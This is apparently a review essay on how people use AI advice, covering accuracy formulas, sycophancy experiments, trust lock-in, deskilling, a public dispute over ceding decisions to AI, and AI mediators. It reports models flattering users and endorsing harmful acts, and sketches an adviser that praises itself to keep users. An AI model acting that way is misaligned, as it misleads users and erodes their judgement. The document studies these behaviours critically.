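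The AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right and the person's own judgement was wrong, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. People similarly give little weight to advice about quantities, but there they can move part of the way toward the advice, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question.

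Berger and colleagues express the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

Here pH is the chance that the person is right without help, and pAI is the chance that the AI is right. HR, the hit rate, is the chance that the person accepts correct advice when it contradicts their answer. FAR, the false alarm rate, is the chance that they accept wrong advice when it contradicts their answer. The formula adds the chances of the three ways to end with the right answer: both are right; the person is right and rejects wrong advice; or the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. It assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees, and that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

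Suppose the person alone is right 70% of the time. With the averages from the datasets, pAI is 0.77, HR is 0.34 and FAR is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The three terms are then:

- 0.70 × 0.77 = 0.539
- 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.80 = 0.129
- 0.30 × 0.77 × 0.34 = 0.079

The total is about 74.6%. The advice has helped the person, but the AI alone would have been right 77% of the time.

People could accept more advice, or they could get better at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate these two changes using signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case. The measure is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. For the rates above, d′ is −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43, which is low. The table keeps the person's and the AI's accuracies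 the same and varies how the person responds to contradicting advice.

| Response to contradicting advice | HR | FAR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects it | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| Average rates in the datasets | 0.34 | 0.20 | 74.6% |
| Accepts most of it, with the same d′ of 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 77.9% |
| Always accepts it | 1 | 1 | 77.0% |
| Accepts it only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 93.1% |

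The third row shows the best result that someone with this d′ could achieve. Greater willingness to accept advice would therefore add about three percentage points, while perfect discrimination would add more than 18. The gain from willingness also depends on the AI being more accurate than the person.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 earlier experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found the same shortfall. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt where they were less accurate. These averages describe older systems, but the formula suggests that better AI would not remove the problem, because as the AI improves, a larger share of the advice people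 reject is correct. The rheumatology students are an exception because they were unusually good at knowing when to disagree.

### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which no one has to evaluate advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, judges the case and breaks the tie. In the river town, the mayor and the AI would each decide whether the levee will hold, and the deputy mayor would judge it separately only if they disagreed.

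If everyone's errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the final answer is right with probability:

pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

With the same inputs, this is 0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162, or about 81.3%. That is almost seven points better than giving the AI's advice to one person, and four points better than the AI alone.

The real gain is smaller because the AI and people tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For example, a blurred photograph of a mole may mislead the AI and both doctors. In the datasets, tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Using those two figures instead of 70% in the calculation lowers the result to about 77.9%, barely above the AI alone. In the actual data, the procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall.

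It also takes more human work. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about a third on average. At that rate, each additional right answer takes about seven extra human judgements. Organisations could reserve their most experienced people for breaking ties, which Berger and colleagues found particularly helpful when the first person was weak.

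The tiebreaker procedure did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time on this task, and the AI was right 87% of the time. With those accuracies, the formula gives about 70% for the tiebreaker procedure, well below the AI alone, because it lets people who are nearly guessing overrule the AI.

The procedure has a more serious drawback for anyone worried about catastrophes. When the AI was wrong, the procedure produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than ordinary advice did, because people given ordinary advice usually stick to their own correct answer when the advice is wrong. The procedure does better on average only because the AI is usually right. If the AI's rare errors were the most harmful ones, a government might reasonably prefer ordinary advice despite its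 lower average score.

Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given, so nobody in the datasets knew they were breaking a tie. A deputy who knew the mayor and the AI disagreed might guess which side each had taken, and so no longer judge independently.

### Whether explanations help people judge advice

Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice when the AI gave explanations. Four of the ten datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answers, for example by highlighting the words in a review that had most influenced its prediction. Dermatologists were no more accurate when they saw an explained diagnosis than when they saw the diagnosis alone.

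Showing an AI's sources can greatly change people's answers, for better and for worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone, then read an AI's answer and the medical literature it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, then answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

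| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The physicians were using a helpful clue, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians rarely rejected that answer. The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive. Someone who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see its sources as supportive, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

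Moral questions usually have no ground truth, but researchers can still test whether an adviser's reasons make any difference. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments at the University of Kent on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

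In the first experiment, people found the same advice about equally persuasive whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In the second, half of the participants first asked a chatbot their own questions, and the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this chatbot far lower than a competent one, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their judgements just as much.

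The third experiment advised all 663 participants to choose the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online, but varied the reasons. Some saw sensible reasons, some saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and adding sensible reasons made no statistically significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it.

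Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and stop deferring when they notice something obviously wrong. That fits the results, but the restated dilemma already mentioned the higher price, which is the main reason to sell online. Participants could have weighed that reason themselves, and if they did, a longer argument for it would have added little. A stronger test would use advice that depends on a reason people are unlikely to think of themselves.

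An explanation may be more useful when people can question it. In the rheumatology trial, the model suggested the juvenile disease to two students who had correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis. They asked it about the age limit for that disease and kept their original diagnosis. Two students are very little evidence, and only half of those using the model asked it any follow-up questions. But their question checked the one fact that could show the advice was wrong, and someone reading a ready-made explanation has no particular reason to check it.

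## When people trust an AI adviser more than it deserves

Persuading people to follow more AI advice helps only if they follow it where it is reliable. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time about the river but only 40% of the time about how neighbouring towns will react to a new levee, while the mayor alone would be right 60% of the time on both. Both kinds of question come up equally often, and the mayor follows the system on only one kind. If the mayor follows it on the river questions, the mayor is right 75% of the time overall. If the mayor follows it just as often, but on the questions about the neighbours, that falls to 50%, which is worse than the 60% the mayor would achieve without the system.

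The mayor therefore needs some way to tell when to trust the system, such as a long record of checked forecasts. A pleasant conversation is a poor guide. Sycophancy can make the advice worse by bending it towards what the user already thinks, and may also make the user trust it more.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a particular claim. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them even though it contradicts what they said.

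Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Another test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

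Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set to either approve or disapprove of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault after approving replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

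Participants also rated the approving chatbot 6% to 9% higher on trust and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence, so labelling AI advice is unlikely to solve the problem.

These experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If people who talked to nobody would have felt as much in the right as those who talked to the flattering chatbot, then the disapproval produced the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation,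 and report that people often read neutral replies as approval.

### A flattering chatbot that moderated people's choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and an investment fund, sharing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice without talking to a chatbot, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

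The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with and flattered users on average. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured polarisation, the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. This gap should grow if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

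| | Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot instead brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Few researchers expected this. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

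Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn most from considerations they had overlooked, which tend to favour the option they are leaning against. Suppose the mayor is leaning towards evacuating and has already thought of two reasons to do so. A sycophantic adviser offers three reasons to evacuate, including those two, and two reasons to stay. The mayor learns one new reason to evacuate but two new reasons to stay. People may also discount flattery, as an employer discounts excellent grades from a school that gives them to everyone.

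The experiment casts doubt on some other explanations. If people had been reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated their choices more, but it moderated them less. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result either, since the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. People also became more accurate, which random confusion would not have caused.

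People who used the more sycophantic chatbot did not end up further apart than people who used no chatbot, but they got almost none of the ordinary chatbot's benefit. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, while apparently reducing their errors by less. Users' confidence can therefore be a misleading measure of how good an adviser is.

### How both results can hold

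Cheng and colleagues compared approval from a chatbot with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Where their comparisons were similar, both found that a more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to where they had started. An adviser can therefore be worse than a franker one but still better than no adviser.

The subject probably matters too. People have little pride at stake when they estimate a tax bill, but when they describe a quarrel they want to have been right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which the user was likely to have neglected. In the other experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments still supported the side the user was leaning against. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm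 where people's identity or self-image is involved. A minister who has publicly defended a failing policy is more like the person describing a quarrel than the one estimating a tax bill.

Nobody has shown directly that these differences explain the contrast. The obvious test would be to have people think about a real conflict either alone or with an ordinary chatbot, then compare how willing they are to apologise.

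The papers also differ on whether the market will make sycophancy worse. Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce it, because users prefer it and models learn from users' ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024, although every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. Users may dislike being told they behaved badly but not want endless praise. If so, the market would keep sycophancy at roughly its present level, which is somewhat reassuring for advice about tax bills but less so for advice about quarrels.

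### Trust that grows with use

Seeing how trust develops takes more than one conversation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who asked a language model for advice about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model used summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Another used a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand. The third had no information about the person and kept none from one day to the next.

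Personalisation had less effect than many people fear. It did not make participants feel closer to the model or regret sharing more. At the end, participants saw AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. All three groups accepted a similar number of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose model remembered them accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

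On the first day, people with a personalised model were less willing to take its advice than people with the impersonal one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the different instructions the researchers gave the personalised models may explain the result instead.

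Repeated use mattered more. In all three groups, people rated the model as more competent and useful as the days passed, and became more willing to take its advice, although the daily changes were small. Trust grew even in the impersonal group, where the model had learned nothing about its users by the fifth day and had not improved. These users may have started out too sceptical, and the study did not measure whether the advice was good enough to justify the extra trust.

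After five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the impersonal and memory groups, but not in the questionnaire group. Every group used an AI, so the study can't establish that AI use caused the fall. If it did, people could be more likely to keep using a bad AI adviser, because asking someone else is one of the main ways to find out that an adviser is wrong.

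### Trust lock-in

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden of Forethought describe how misplaced trust could become permanent. People adopt tools they trust, and tools that many people use gain further trust. This is normally harmless, and it is how good products spread. It becomes trust lock-in, a state in which people keep relying on an adviser that does not deserve it because early trust sustains itself, when the process goes as follows:

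1. A mediocre adviser arrives before any good alternative, or someone with an agenda releases a slanted adviser that appears neutral.
2. People start using it because there is nothing better, and come to trust it.
3. Others adopt it because so many people already have.
4. A better adviser appears, but people ask the old one whether to switch. Its developer profits from keeping them, so the old adviser praises itself and disparages its rival.
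5. Most people stay, and few of them ever see the evidence that would change their minds.

An early lead can help a mediocre adviser spread. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of towns use a mediocre adviser and 10% use a better one. From time to time, each town asks three other towns at random which adviser they use and copies the majority. The chance that at least two of the three use the mediocre adviser is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. This is higher than its current 90% share, so the mediocre adviser gains towns even though every town is free to switch.

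Suppose a fraction *f* of the towns that reconsider ignore the other towns' choices and choose by published test results, which favour the better adviser. If the mediocre adviser has a share *s* of all towns, the proportion of reconsidering towns that choose it is (1 − *f*)(3*s*² − 2*s*³). When *f* is one in ten, the mediocre adviser's share falls to about 83% and stays there, but at two in ten it eventually loses every town. The threshold is one in nine, so a modest increase in the number of people who consult independent tests could determine whether the mediocre adviser survives.

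Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose remedies of this kind. The first is open auditing, which lets outsiders examine how an adviser works and measure how it behaves. People who disagree about which adviser deserves trust can then settle the dispute by inspecting the records. Developers would also have less reason to build misleading advisers if they expected to be caught.

Their second remedy is independent public evaluation. The organisations with enough computing power to build the best advisers may want profit or political influence, while those with better motives may have less money. Testing other people's advisers is cheaper than building one, so a poorer organisation could still do it and put pressure on richer ones. In an earlier essay for Forethought, Finnveden similarly wanted as many people as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust to verify AI methods.

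Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before an AI model is released. These tests can be run without knowing the right answer, but they could miss a consistent error in advice on strategy or ethics.

Trust lock-in is a forecast, and researchers have not observed it in AI advisers. There is also some evidence that people notice when a model improves. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who did not know which model they were using were about 5 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. But the researchers had assigned them to both models, and someone who never tries a rival adviser can't make that comparison.

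Delaying AI advisers might not help, because some adviser will be first no matter when they arrive. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden point out that if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, less careful developers will get an early lead. They are most concerned about tools that judge which public claims are true. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have. Once AI can do most of the development, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organisations can buy that just as easily.

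### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on an adviser may also lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI assistance. In procedures done without AI, these doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

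This was an observational study, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period. The review treats the result as early and contested evidence, and notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of AI. It also cites research on airline pilots, which fits the worry about checking more closely. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

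Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, but most are short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several. In randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. In another experiment, programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people did better while the AI was helping them, but their accuracy on new items right after the help ended fell from week to week. An earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues found no loss of skill after assistance ended.

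How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, though they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder. The paper recommends having people attempt a problem before seeing the AI's answer, or giving them hints instead of solutions.

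Losing a skill matters less when the tool that replaces it is almost never wrong, as with calculators and long division, than when the tool is an AI adviser that sometimes errs. By Berger and colleagues' formula, advice from an AI that is right 77% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 74.6%, if they respond to it as people did on average. If years of reliance lowered the person's own accuracy to 60% and nothing else changed, their accuracy with the AI's advice would be 67.7%, below the 70% they once managed alone.

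The person could avoid that loss by deferring more, but would then be less able to tell when deferring is a mistake. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of such risks, describes a study of office workers who learned new skills with an AI assistant. They were worse at answering technical questions about those skills and at identifying the AI's limitations, yet more confident in what it could do. If this pattern is common, people come to trust AI more as they become less able to check whether it deserves that trust, which makes trust lock-in more likely.

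### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how far people should eventually trust AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show they are safer.

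Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Executives at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

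Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article by Castro (2026), reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI doing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports automating tasks much more, with limits where this threatens severe job losses or where AI helps to build its successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

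Dario Amodei's argument against government by AI would apply even if AI made no mistakes. In a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared the case for such government with the old claim that autocrats decide better and faster than democracies. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. On this view, no record of good decisions would justify letting an AI govern, although a perfect driving record would justify letting one drive. He wants AI to help citizens find common ground and reach compromises while people make the political decisions.

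The distinction between safety-critical tasks and acts of government is clear for cars and parliaments, but less so for decisions in between. Ordering an evacuation, for example, is a safety-critical task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an act of government that forces people from their homes. Self-driving cars are also a limited comparison. Researchers can count their crashes over millions of journeys, but no comparable record could show that an AI is better at deciding whether to go to war.

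Keeping people formally in charge would not be enough either. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could make decisions people "no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. A government in that position could still sign every order, but it could not know whether its adviser's advice was worth following.

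## How advice to individuals affects the choices of a group

Two rival governments might end up worse off with advisers than without them, even if each could tell exactly how far to trust its own. The outcome for each government depends on what the other does, and an adviser that serves one side recommends what is best for that side alone. A group can also lose accuracy when all its members consult the same adviser, because they then make the same mistakes.

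### Two rivals with honest advisers

In two new versions of the earlier game, two countries can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. The table shows the points one country receives in each version. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| The country | Its rival | First game | First game with a penalty of 2 for racing | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
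| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In the first game, racing earns a country one point more than holding back, whatever its rival does. As in the earlier arms-race example, honest advisers would therefore recommend racing to both countries, which would end up with 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Less accurate advice could have left both better off. If both governments had wrongly believed that racing always backfires, they would have held back, and an accurate adviser who corrected the mistake would have left each with one point less.

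A 2-point penalty for racing reverses the advice. Whatever the rival does, racing now earns one point less than holding back, so an adviser that serves only its own country recommends holding back. Each country gets 3 points, and neither incurs the penalty.

In the second game, racing always earns 3 points, while holding back earns 4 if the rival holds back too and nothing otherwise. Holding back therefore earns more on average only if the chance that the rival holds back is above 75%. Private advice may not make the governments that confident. Suppose both advisers recommend holding back, but each government thinks there is only a 70% chance that its rival has received the same advice and will follow it. Holding back then earns an average of 2.8 points (70% of 4), so both race.

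Public advice can solve this problem. If the two governments hear the recommendation together, each knows that the other has heard it, and each knows that the other knows this. That can make each government more than 75% confident that the other will hold back, which makes holding back the better choice without any penalty. The same announcement would fail in the first game, where racing gains a point even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

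Public advice might not be enough in the second game either. If each government thinks there is a 30% chance that companies in the other country will race no matter what their government decides, holding back is again worth only 2.8 points.

### Checking that a rival has held back

The penalty in the first game works only if someone can tell who has raced. Suppose inspectors catch a racing country with probability *d* and wrongly accuse one that held back with probability *f*. On average, a country then loses 2*d* points in penalties if it races and 2*f* if it holds back. Racing gains one point before penalties, so holding back is better only if 2(*d* − *f*) is more than 1, which means *d* − *f* must be more than 0.5. Inspectors who catch 90% of racers and wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent would be good enough, with a difference of 0.8, but catching 60% and wrongly accusing 20% would give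 a difference of only 0.4.

Someone also has to impose the penalty, and there may be no authority above two states that can do so. But a country that discovers its rival racing can start racing too. If the first game repeats every year, a cheat gets 4 points a year until the rival finds out and 2 a year after that, compared with 3 a year for holding back. The cheat's gain over holding back is gone by the end of the second year if discovery takes one year, and by the end of the sixth if it takes three. Fast verification can therefore partly replace an enforcer, unless racing wins the contest outright before anyone notices.

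Countries may refuse inspection because the inspectors would learn their secrets. Qureshi hopes that "structured transparency" tools would let each side detect a specific threat, such as a dangerous weapon, without the loss of privacy that ordinary surveillance involves. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI intermediaries that could examine highly sensitive information but could not disclose it to the other party. Such an intermediary might read a data centre's records and report only whether the country had kept the agreement.

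The same sketches include automated negotiation, in which AI systems bargain for each party through a neutral mediator, and cheap arbitration by AI adjudicators. In the first game, negotiators would seek a deal such as the 2-point penalty, inspectors would watch for racing, and adjudicators would settle disputes about whether a country had raced. This depends on both countries trusting the systems. If a company in one country built the inspector, the other country would want proof that it wasn't also being used for spying.

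These tools could also help groups cooperate in ways that harm other people. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether coordination technology is more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion. Two firms that agree to fix prices face the same problem as the two countries, because each gains by secretly undercutting the other. A tool that verified their prices would help them keep to the agreement, and their customers would pay more.

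### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could mediate between members of the public who disagree, by finding a position they can share. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

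Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part, usually in groups of five. They considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and communicated only through the system. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank these drafts, and the system combined the predictions as if counting votes in a ranked-choice election.
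4. The participants ranked the statements that the system returned, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
5. The system drafted revised statements in response to the criticisms, and the participants voted again.

To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups with a sixth member who acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had received instructions but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform an experienced mediator. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, writing statements in seconds while people needed several minutes.

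The process also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to different views does not explain the effect. Mediation by either an AI or a human may explain it, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

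The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, apparently did not produce agreement by ignoring the minority. The minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. Judging by the wording of the group statements, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first versions and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

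These results do not show that the groups reached better conclusions, because the questions had no agreed answer and the system did not check facts. If five residents of the river town all wrongly believed that engineers had rebuilt the levee last year, the Habermas Machine could write them a clear, fair and popular statement based on that mistake.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university job, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four of each candidate's ten ratings, and each member alone saw two more. Each member's information made a different candidate look best, so the group could identify the right one only by sharing what they knew. Groups often fail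 at this because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

In some groups, GPT-5 read the online chat and intervened when it judged that doing so would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer.

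Without an AI facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). When the AI addressed the whole group, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), and the result was the same when it messaged each member privately. Groups in which the AI addressed everyone together also revealed more of the private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7.

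The experiment is good evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision without knowing the answer, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. A group counted as successful only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of these groups may have succeeded because the AI helped two members who already had the right answer persuade the third.

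A larger study from Google DeepMind found no clear increase in agreement when AI facilitators joined group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. The choices affected real donations totalling $7,200. In the main comparison, 675 people talked with two kinds of AI facilitator and with none. Agreement after discussion was high, with a median score of about 91 out of 100 in the first round, so the facilitators had little room to increase it.

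The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one kind of facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the other, than when people talked without a facilitator. This analysis was exploratory, but chance would rarely produce differences that large. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators drew attention to unusual proposals by repeating them in summaries, so even a facilitator with no preference could influence the result.

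Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone. But messages were no more evenly divided among participants than before, and people wrote slightly fewer overall. A town council that judged its AI mediator by how fair meetings felt could miss both problems.

### Public consultations and their critics

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks than mediation. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* collects 50 cases from 22 countries and finds that the most common uses are analysing comments, answering questions and translating. The UK government may need 25 analysts for three months to process a consultation with 30,000 responses. In a 2025 test, its AI tool Consult identified themes well enough to speed up this work, but had difficulty detecting when a theme was missing.

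In 2021, 514 Chileans discussed pensions and healthcare online for three days, while an AI facilitator divided speaking time among them. Cases like this show that such tools can work outside a laboratory, but not whether AI improved the resulting decisions.

The missing themes matter because they may be the concerns of a minority. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 raise its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group these under "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg adds that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are, and that public bodies mostly lack the expertise to check the summaries.

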